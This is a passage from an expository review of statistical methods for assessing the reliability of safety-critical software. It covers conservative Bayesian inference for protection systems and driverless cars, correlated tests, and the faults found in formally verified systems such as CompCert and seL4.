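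The number of products matters more than the length of their records. In a simplified version of the model, every imperfect product has a pfd of 10⁻³. Ten products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduce the doubt from 5% to 2.1%. Running each of the ten for a hundred times as long makes no appreciable difference, whereas 50 products with 10,000 demands each reduce the doubt to 0.05%. But few makers of protection systems have built 50 comparable products, and nobody will build more just to collect evidence.

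### Whether anyone can measure similarity

This calculation treats the earlier products and the new one as independent draws from a single population. Zhao and colleagues find this assumption most convincing for a product line, in which the same team at one company uses the same methods under similar budgets and deadlines. It is harder to believe for all the software that an industry has written to a certain standard, because closer study would probably reveal systematic differences. The assessor must also trust the failure reports from every product equally, and must not have chosen the earlier products because they did well.

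One objection is that nobody can measure how similar the products are. The problem is worse when no product has ever failed, because the data then contain no information about how much the products differ. Zhao and colleagues answer that every statistical prediction about an individual case depends on the same judgement. That is true, but their answer doesn't show how much a wrong judgement would affect the assessment.

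Suppose the assessor whose doubt fell from 5% to 0.05% after 50 clean products sees a 10% chance that the new product does not belong with the others, which would make their records irrelevant. If the original 5% doubt still applies in that case, the total doubt is about 0.1 × 5% + 0.05%, or 0.55%, which is still a large improvement. But the original doubt may have been mostly about this possibility, for instance because the company had just changed its methods. In the worst case, all 5% was about this possibility, and the 50 clean products do not reduce it. An assessor can use the method without measuring similarity, but cannot safely claim less doubt about the product than they have about whether it is similar to the others.

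The same mathematics applies to a single product installed at many plants. In that case k can be large and the products are identical, but the plants have to be similar. A probability of imperfection obtained this way cannot be used in Littlewood and Rushby's formula pA × pB, because it describes a randomly chosen plant, while pA is specific to the plant under assessment.

### Replacing software with a better version

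Similarity is easiest to defend when an operator replaces a system with a newer one that does the same job in the same place. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes this case with a single number c, the assessor's confidence that the new version's pfd is no higher than the old one's. Regulators already use informal versions of this idea. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "globally at least equivalent", and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simpler approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

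If c is 1, the new version is certainly no worse than the old one. Using what is known about the old version's pfd as the prior for the new one is then cautious before testing, but can be badly optimistic after it. In an invented example, the old version is equally likely to be perfect or to have a pfd of 10⁻². The new version is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise has a pfd of 10⁻³.

| | Prior borrowed from the old version | Correct prior for the new version |
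|---|---|---|
| pfd if imperfect | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| Mean pfd before testing | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Probability of perfection after 1,000 clean demands | 0.99996 | 0.73 |
| Mean pfd after 1,000 clean demands | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The borrowed prior is initially ten times too pessimistic but eventually becomes about 600 times too optimistic. Like the uniform prior for imperfect programs, it assumes that tests would easily expose any faults, whereas the improvement has made any remaining fault harder to find.

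The error is often smaller than this. Littlewood and colleagues work out the worst case for an old version whose pfd has a beta distribution with a mean of 10⁻³. In their worst-case prior, the new version is exactly as good as the old one if the old one was very good. Otherwise, it has improved only enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests.

| Clean demands on the new version | Mean pfd, borrowed prior | Mean pfd, worst case |
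|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Here the borrowed prior is too optimistic by at most a factor of three. The invented example is much worse because it has a gap between perfection and faults that tests easily expose.

Littlewood and colleagues also show why some probability that the old version was perfect helps the assessment. If an assessor's only belief about the old version is 99% confidence that its pfd was below 10⁻³, the worst-case mean pfd for the new version can never fall below 10⁻³, even if improvement is certain. But if the old version was perfect and the new one is no worse, the new one must be perfect too. If these two conditions have probabilities θA and c, the new version's probability of perfection is at least θA + c − 1. For θA = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this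 lower bound is 0.4, and 10,000 demands without failure reduce the worst-case mean to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

As far as Littlewood and colleagues knew, nobody had ever estimated c in practice. They suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for a bug fix, because programmers trying to remove a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. But the guarantee is of little use for bug fixes, because a version that needed a safety-critical fix was not perfect. Its θA is therefore zero, and θA + c − 1 cannot be positive.

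### How much the old version's record is worth

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, add the old version's failure-free operation to the calculation and look more closely at the grounds for claiming that the new version is better. One of the strongest grounds is the addition of an independent monitor that can trigger the safety action by itself. The new system then fails only on demands where the old one would have failed, so its pfd cannot be higher, whatever the old pfd was. Better development methods give weaker grounds, because a good process occasionally produces a bad product. The same reasoning applies to one system in two environments, such as a stress test with extra difficult demands followed by ordinary use.

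In their main numerical case, the assessor wants 95% confidence that the new version's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The assessor is 90% confident that each version achieves 10⁻¹⁰, 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, and certain that neither is better than 10⁻¹⁵. If the old version is left out of the argument, the new one needs 75.5 million clean demands. Their formula gives the following requirements when it is included:

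| Clean demands on the old version | Clean demands needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1.0 billion |

At best, the old version's record reduces the testing needed by more than three quarters. In the first row, using that record is worse than ignoring it, because the worst-case prior puts some of the probability that the new version is excellent on the case where the old version always fails. A single success by the old version rules out that case, which lowers confidence in the new version.

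The last two rows are stranger because an extremely good record for the old version counts against its replacement. The worst-case prior also allows for an old version at 10⁻¹⁵ and a new one that only just misses 10⁻⁸. An old version at 10⁻¹⁰ would very probably have failed within 100 billion demands, so a clean record leaves the assessor with the pairing of 10⁻¹⁵ and a new version that just misses 10⁻⁸. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this belief and agree that experience would not usually support it, but nothing the assessor has stated excludes it. They recommend responding to an absurd worst case by looking for evidence the assessor has left out, and warn against choosing the form of the improvement claim that gives the best number.

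### Starting small

A new kind of product has no predecessors, so its own early operation has to supply the evidence. Companies commonly start with a few units and add more if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) formalises this practice, mainly for self-driving vehicles. It uses Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case bound on survival to calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation for which the risk of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. The horizon grows with each period of operation without a mishap.

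The horizon's length in calendar time depends on how fast the fleet grows. The next table applies the bound to a fleet that has just finished its first year without a mishap. The growing fleet started with no vehicles and adds them at a steady rate, so its total operation increases with the square of time.

| Prior probability of perfection | Risk limit | Further operation ÷ past operation | Horizon, constant fleet | Horizon, growing fleet |
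|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 3.1 | 3.1 years | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.29 | 3.5 months | 7 weeks |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.20 | 2.4 months | 5 weeks |

A company that wants to grow faster must accept a higher risk or provide better evidence of perfection. Before the system has handled any demand without failing, the worst case is an imperfect system that fails immediately, so with P = 0.9 the risk is 10%, which is above both limits. The first demands must therefore take place where a failure does no harm.

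The calculation uses the independent-trials model, so it applies only to a product that doesn't change in a stable environment. Bishop and colleagues think the model is tolerable if mishaps are rare. Frequent software updates are a more serious problem. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends the improvement argument to vehicles that keep changing.

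Early operation is risky even for products with very strong safety cases. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider an aircraft with a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁹ per flight. If the claim has a 99% chance of being right, and the pfd is certainly no worse than 10⁻³ even if the claim is wrong, the worst-case risk on the next flight is about 10⁻⁵. That is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

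The fallback figure of 10⁻³ therefore matters more at first than the main claim. Strigini (2025) uses this to explain why regulators like to see supporting arguments that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. These arguments limit the initial risk but eventually stop helping. For a fallback of 10⁻³, this happens after roughly 1,000 failure-free demands, when the worst-case pfd is already below 10⁻³. A fleet of 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year reaches that number in about three days. A reactor protection system that meets two demands a year will depend on its fallback argument for its whole life, unless engineers supply the missing demands by testing.

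## Road vehicles, correlated tests and observed failures, 2019–2025

Most of the results so far assume that the system has never failed and that its demands are independent. Driverless cars satisfy neither assumption, because they occasionally crash and a fleet may meet the same awkward situation many times in a week. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers at City and elsewhere extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to records that contain failures and to tests that may be correlated.

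### How far a driverless car would have to drive

The usual starting point is a calculation from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles would show that driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers do. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one demand, the target is a probability of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and 95% confidence requires

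ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. They would also need luck, since a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers could expect three deaths over that distance.

Allowing for deaths during testing makes the task much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes similar estimates: 5 billion miles from RAND for showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, 5 billion from Volvo for a 50% improvement, and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%.

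Peter Bishop, one of the originators of CBI, proposed an easier target in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a system safety mailing list. He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. Crashes are so much more common than deaths that about a million miles would be enough. But the argument assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's, and counting crashes cannot confirm that.

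### Adding what the assessor already believes

Kalra and Paddock's calculation takes no account of how engineers designed and checked the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used CBI to include that evidence, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the work. Let p be the unknown probability of a fatality per mile. The assessor states two beliefs:

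- with probability θ, the car meets an engineering goal ε, so that p ≤ ε;
- p is certainly no lower than a floor f, because even a car with perfect software can lose a tyre on a motorway.

In the main example, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times safer than human drivers, and f is 10⁻¹⁵.

Suppose that the cars cause k deaths in n miles. The likelihood of that record is L(p) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For any target b above ε, the theorem gives the lowest confidence that p meets the target as

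θL(p₁) ÷ [θL(p₁) + (1 − θ)L(p₂)].

Here p₁ is the value between f and ε that makes the record least likely, and p₂ is the value at or above b that makes it most likely. The prior again has only two points. It assumes that the record was as unlikely as possible if the car is good and as likely as possible if it is bad.

When nobody has died, p₁ is ε and p₂ is b. Solving for n gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that the car at least matches human drivers:

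| Prior confidence in the engineering goal (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |

The first and last rows are Zhao and colleagues' figures. The middle row, calculated with the same formula, nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so in this example the classical method gives about the same answer as CBI with an even prior. CBI can require less testing than the classical method, and none at θ = 0.95, but only because the assessor starts with more confidence.

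Engineers cannot yet prove the correctness of the machine-learned software that does most of the driving, so Zhao and colleagues look to a separate safety subsystem for that confidence. Its job is simple, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, and it can avoid machine learning, which makes conventional verification possible. Such evidence might well support some confidence in a goal, but 90 per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a lot to base on it. The researchers do not insist on that goal.

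If the target b is no higher than ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero whatever the mileage, because the assessor has stated no belief that favours any value below ε. Modest targets are much easier to meet. For a farm or factory vehicle with a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a target of 10⁻³, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs about 830 failure-free miles, compared with 3,000 under the classical method.

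### After the first death

A single death changes these figures drastically. The next table applies the theorem and the classical formula to the human-level target.

| Method | Miles needed, no deaths | Miles needed, one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 435 million |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

The death moves p₁ from the goal, ε, down to the floor, f, so the worst case now places all of the assessor's 90% belief at a fatality rate of 10⁻¹⁵. A car with that rate would almost never have killed anyone, so the death counts heavily against that belief. The required distance therefore depends on the floor, which the assessor included mainly to allow for burst tyres. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would reduce the distance from 1.56 billion miles to 920 million, and with a floor of zero no distance would be enough.

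Zhao and colleagues also consider a case with 43 deaths and a target 20% below the human rate. CBI requires 79 billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion. They compare these figures with RAND's 5 billion, but RAND's figure is for showing only that the car beats human drivers, a weaker claim than beating them by 20%. For the weaker claim, CBI would still need 64 billion.

A safety record from one city is weaker evidence of safety in another. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for them, the cars need another 19 million miles there without a death. With 80% confidence, they need around 170 million, more than they needed in the first city.

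Companies also report *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues found that models of the falling disengagement rate help with planning tests, but rejected the trend as evidence of safety. As the car improves, its safety driver may pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary. A company may also work on reducing the disengagement rate instead of the danger.

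### What the current record supports

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 serious-injury or fatal crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The company calculates that this is 55 fewer crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies that its cars had three such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58.

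With ordinary statistics, three events in 271.3 million miles give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.029 per million miles, less than a seventh of the human benchmark. An independent study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Bishop correctly predicted that crash rates would be measurable long before death rates.

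Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give a fatality rate. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the company has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles and long ago passed the CBI figure of 69 million. If one was fatal, it has covered less than a fifth of the distance that CBI requires with θ = 0.9. Both comparisons are rough, because the target is based on all American roads and vehicles in 2013, while Waymo's cars, as Quartz (2026) notes, drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

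### When one test resembles the next

All these calculations assume that, for a given p, the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. There are good reasons to doubt this. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, so a system that meets one tends to meet several. A failure can also corrupt the program's memory and cause another, and bad weather can affect many consecutive miles.

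Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the pfd p and the probability s that a failure follows a failure. The overall chance of failure has to be p on every demand. A share ps of it comes from cases where the previous demand also failed, so the rest must come from cases where it succeeded. The chance of failing after a success is therefore p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − p), and the chance of n clean demands in a row is

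(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − s)/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If s equals p, the demands are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If s is greater than p, both failures and successes cluster. The next table shows the effect for a pfd of 10⁻³.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (s) | Chance of 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.367 |
| 0.001 (independent) | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.606 |
| 0.9 | 0.904 |
| 1 | 0.999 |

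The negative correlation in the first row makes almost no difference. Positive correlation makes a mediocre system much more likely to achieve a clean record. In the last row, the system fails either on every demand or on none, so a million successes provide no more evidence than one.

### Putting the doubt into the prior

Few assessors could give a value for s, but many would have some doubt that their tests are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor state one probability that the tests are positively correlated and another that they are negatively correlated. CBI then assigns these probabilities to the values of p and s that least support the claim. Salako and Zhao's first paper on the subject requires a complete prior for the pfd, whereas *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* requires only a confidence θ that the pfd is no higher than a goal ε.

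Let D be the probability of positive correlation. After n clean demands, the lowest confidence that the pfd is below b is very nearly

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − D)(1 − b)ⁿ + D(1 − b)],

provided that D is no more than 1 − θ. The middle term in the denominator represents a bad system under independent tests, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. The last term represents a bad system under perfectly correlated tests, and it does not shrink at all. Since θ(1 − ε)ⁿ does shrink, though slowly, the last term eventually dominates.

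In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor is 75% confident in a goal, ε, of 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim 10⁻⁴. The table adds a 1% doubt about independence. In its last column, the 75% is confidence in perfection, so ε is zero.

| Clean demands | No doubt | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, possible perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
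| 300,000 | over 99.99% | 78.9% | 98.7% |
| 1 million | over 99.99% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

With a 1% doubt, confidence peaks at about 97.5% and then falls towards zero as the failure-free record grows. After enough tests, even a system that meets the goal of 10⁻⁵ would probably have failed, so the assessor comes to suspect that the tests were all easy or that the test oracle missed failures. A perfect system could produce the same record under sound tests, so confidence in the last column never falls. It levels off at θ ÷ [θ + D(1 − b)] because failure-free tests cannot distinguish a perfect system from a flawed test.

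Claims at high confidence are especially sensitive to doubt about independence. In Salako and Zhao's example, an assessor who has seen 100,000 failure-free tests and is certain they are independent can claim, with 99% confidence, a pfd of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a system that might meet a goal of 10⁻⁵, and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for one that might be perfect. For the first system, a 0.35% doubt about independence raises the pfd to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. As a rule of thumb, a claim at 99% confidence holds only if D is well below a hundredth of θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.

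Taken literally, the model has an odd consequence in the extreme case, s = 1. A system that has succeeded once will never fail again, so an assessor who has lost all confidence in the pfd should still expect faultless service. The loss of confidence matters only if real operation differs from the tests, for instance because the tests were too easy. Salako and Zhao intend that interpretation, but the model does not describe how testing and operation differ. They suggest examining whether predictions of failure-free operation are less sensitive to such doubts than bounds on the pfd. An assessor can also address these doubts directly by checking how the testers sampled the demands and whether the oracle catches known failures.

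The possibility of perfection doesn't help with driverless cars, since nobody expects their learned software to be free of faults. A few failures can help, however, because tests that produce both failures and successes cannot be perfectly correlated. The worst case must then use a lower value of s, and a long enough run of successes brings confidence back towards certainty. That run may have to be very long, and longer still if the failures were consecutive.

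Testing can also be futile from the start. If isolated failures occur and D is at least as large as θ, the worst case can assign all of the assessor's confidence in the goal to perfectly correlated tests. The mixed record has ruled out perfect correlation, so the guaranteed confidence is zero and more testing does not raise it.

### A general solution for beliefs about ranges

Each of these CBI results has its own theorem for a particular set of beliefs. Salako and Muhammad solved a general version of the problem for independent demands in November 2025. In their version, the assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of ranges and states a probability for each. After the system handles n demands correctly and fails on k others, the assessor wants to know how likely it is to handle the next m without failure.

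The first step is to show that one pfd in each range is enough to represent any prior. The difficulty is that the worst pfd in one range depends on the answer, which depends on the choices in all the other ranges. A *fixed point* resolves this circularity. Start with a guess G for the survival probability. In each range, choose the pfd p that makes

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ × [(1 − p)ᵐ − G]

as small as possible. The first part is the likelihood of the record, and the bracket is negative for systems that would do worse than the guess. Among such systems, the rule looks for one that fits the record well. Among systems that would do better than the guess, it looks for one that fits badly. The chosen pfds give a new survival probability, which becomes the next guess. When the guess stops changing, it is the worst case. Salako and Muhammad prove that the solution is unique, and their calculations converged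 quickly in every case they checked.

They compare the result with that from a uniform prior, under which 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46. For CBI they keep only the uniform prior's probabilities that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and a limit y, or above y. The table shows the total number of demands needed for the same claim, including those that failed.

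| Failures | Uniform prior | CBI, y = 10⁻⁴ | CBI, y = 2 × 10⁻⁵ | CBI, y = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 39,294 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 59,357 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 82,957 | 86,230 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 252,964 | 256,362 |

With no failures, CBI requires roughly nine or ten times as much testing as a uniform prior. For y = 10⁻⁴, the uniform prior spreads 99.99% of its probability evenly between 10⁻⁴ and 1, and a few thousand failure-free demands eliminate nearly all of it. The worst-case prior puts the same 99.99% at a pfd of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, where testing is much less likely to reveal a failure. Much of the difference therefore comes from reducing a complete prior to three numbers. The comparison is less useful for judging how much testing a real assessor would need, because a uniform prior is so unrealistic for safety-critical software.

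The second column also shows that restarting the count after a repair is more lenient than keeping the failure on the record, although it looks cautious. If the failure comes during a test of 4,602 demands, restarting takes at most 9,204 demands in all, whereas keeping the failure on the record takes 9,229. Salako and Muhammad credit this point to a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright, who assume that the repair did not change the system's reliability.

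### Beliefs that cannot recover from a failure

An assessor who divides the possible pfds into only two ranges is no better off after a failure than one who states only a probability of perfection. In the worst case, the pfd is zero in the lower range and close to 1 in the upper range, so one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of survival to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

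Assigning some belief to a middle range of failure probabilities, where the system is very good but not perfect, prevents this. The lower end of the range must be above zero, so that a failure cannot rule it out, and the upper end, y, must be low enough to support the claim. As successes accumulate after a failure, the guaranteed chance of surviving m demands rises towards (1 − y)ᵐ. For m = 10,000, that limit is 90.5% if y is 10⁻⁵, but only 0.0045% if y is 10⁻³. In the table's example, any y above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ would make the claim impossible after one failure.

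The floor of 10⁻¹⁵ serves the same purpose in the vehicle studies by keeping the failure rate of good cars above zero. Because the floor is so close to zero, it has little effect, and so many more test miles are needed to demonstrate reliability after one death.

### Useful or prohibitive

Zhao and colleagues argue that the larger mileages serve public safety, because CBI excludes optimism that an assessor might unknowingly build into a prior. Salako and Muhammad defend the zero after a failure on similar grounds. This argument is strong for a reactor's protection system, where testing is cheap and a mistake could be disastrous.

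The case for conservatism is weaker for cars. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, people will die in crashes the cars would have avoided during each year spent accumulating test miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some uncertainty would remain whatever the method, and called for regulations that can adapt as evidence comes in. A rule that demanded 1.56 billion miles after a single death would keep even an excellent car off the road for years, and most of those miles would be needed only to rule out an absurd possibility.

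The worst case is more useful for finding out which belief is missing. Suppose the assessor with θ = 0.9 can also justify assigning 80 of those 90 percentage points to fatality rates between 10⁻¹¹ and the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The distance required after one death then falls from 1.56 billion miles to about 720 million, which is still more than twice as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

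## What faults found in verified software say about the numbers, 2009–2026

The probabilities of imperfection (pnp) used so far for verified channels, such as Littlewood and Rushby's 10⁻² and Rushby's 10⁻⁴, were judgements. Researchers have since searched for faults in several programs that have machine-checked proofs. Their counts show fairly clearly where such programs go wrong, but give much less evidence of how often they do.

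### A compiler with a proof

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, so a bug in it can make a correct program run incorrectly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) searched for such bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result under the C standard, so when two compilers give different results, at least one is wrong. In three years the team tested eleven compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

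One of the eleven was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The team found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in a front end that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced invalid instructions, which the assembler rejected.

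The team found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the stage that rewrites programs to make them faster. In the open-source compilers GCC and LLVM, this stage accounted for 124 of the 281 bugs the team reported. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong code generated by the version under development.

This is good evidence that the proof worked, but it does not establish perfection. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. LLVM 2.8, which has no proof, mistranslated only about two in a million of the programs, so a compiler can have faults and still pass many such tests.

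### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during more than eight months of searching in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers read the code, ran the systems while a tool dropped, duplicated and reordered messages, and checked whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others.

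Eleven of the faults were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers had assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Chapar accepted duplicate messages, which allowed an old update to overwrite a newer one.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. The server did so anyway, but after the researchers changed seven lines to disable this safeguard, it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, a check in an example program tested a condition that was always true.

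The other three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. One script stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so if the prover crashed, the script reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, the difficult rules for keeping the computers consistent. Of the 555 bugs they sampled from four unverified systems, 12 were mistakes of this kind. They warn against comparing the two groups' bug totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have more features and many more users.

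### The seL4 kernel

The longest record belongs to seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate. Its developers completed the proof that its C code meets its specification in July 2009. Klein (2009) explained that the proof assumed the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and covered everything else. For some processors, a later method checks the compiled code directly, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code, along with devices that can write directly to memory.

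The developers found 16 faults through testing and another 460 while constructing the proof (Heiser, 2009). Of those 460, 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code during more than 15 years of testing and use. The foundation promotes seL4, but it also publishes the kernel's defects, including small ones in every class of code that the proofs do not cover.

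In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced a more serious fault. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes how a program with enough privileges could crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. Every earlier version had this fault, including verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works correctly. A second fault allowed one program to overwrite a value that another had stored in a processor register.

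The code had been public since 2014, so the cache fault went unnoticed for about 12 years in a kernel that many experts had studied. It could not affect systems built with the foundation's two standard frameworks, which do not give programs the necessary privileges. Such a system could have been perfect despite the fault, because perfection depends only on the demands that can occur.

Unverified configurations have also had serious faults. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash that had been possible on some Intel-type processors since version 4.0.0. The proofs are covering more of the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification, completed the proof of a configuration for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, which revealed some of the faults fixed in version 16. But Heiser (2026) notes that the verification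 still applies only to a single processor core. For version 17, developers audited the code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, with reporting some of the issues.

### Where the faults were

The table sorts the faults described above, except crashes of CompCert itself. For seL4, it includes only the two faults that version 16 fixed in verified configurations.

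| Location of the fault | CompCert | Three distributed systems | seL4 version 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification or formal model | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unverified surrounding code | 6 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| Hardware management that the proof takes for granted | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Verified code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rushby expected wrong formalization to be the main hazard, followed by incompleteness, with flaws in the verification system a distant third. In these counts, incompleteness is by far the most common problem, accounting for 19 of the 26 faults in the second and third rows.

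The order may partly reflect how people searched. A test can expose a bad network routine directly, but a missing requirement causes no failure until someone writes a program that violates it. Neither of the two specification faults in the distributed systems made a server give a wrong result. The three prototypes also had far more unverified code around them than the small monitors Rushby had in mind. In seL4, where the proof exposed the faults, specification errors were common.

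The tools did worse than expected, with three faults, almost as many as the specifications. All three were in one system, and the critical ones were in a build script and in the handling of interruptions, outside the part that reasons about proofs. A prover's small trusted core doesn't protect against a script that misreads its output, so an assessor who allows 10⁻⁵ for the tools has to include the scripts.

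### When AI writes the proof

These studies cover few products because proofs took so much work. Heiser says seL4 took 25 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions at 239 points where a program can call one of the libraries, for any input under 64 megabytes. The theorems apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The formal statements were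 converted automatically from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs. While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

Nobody has to read 180 million lines to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI can make any number of mistakes when writing a proof, because a small checking program rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines and passed six checkers.

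A proof checker cannot establish that a theorem is the one people wanted. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. This is the closest thing here to a measured frequency of wrong formalization, and it is more than a thousand times the 10⁻⁴ that Rushby thought an assessor could assign to this hazard.

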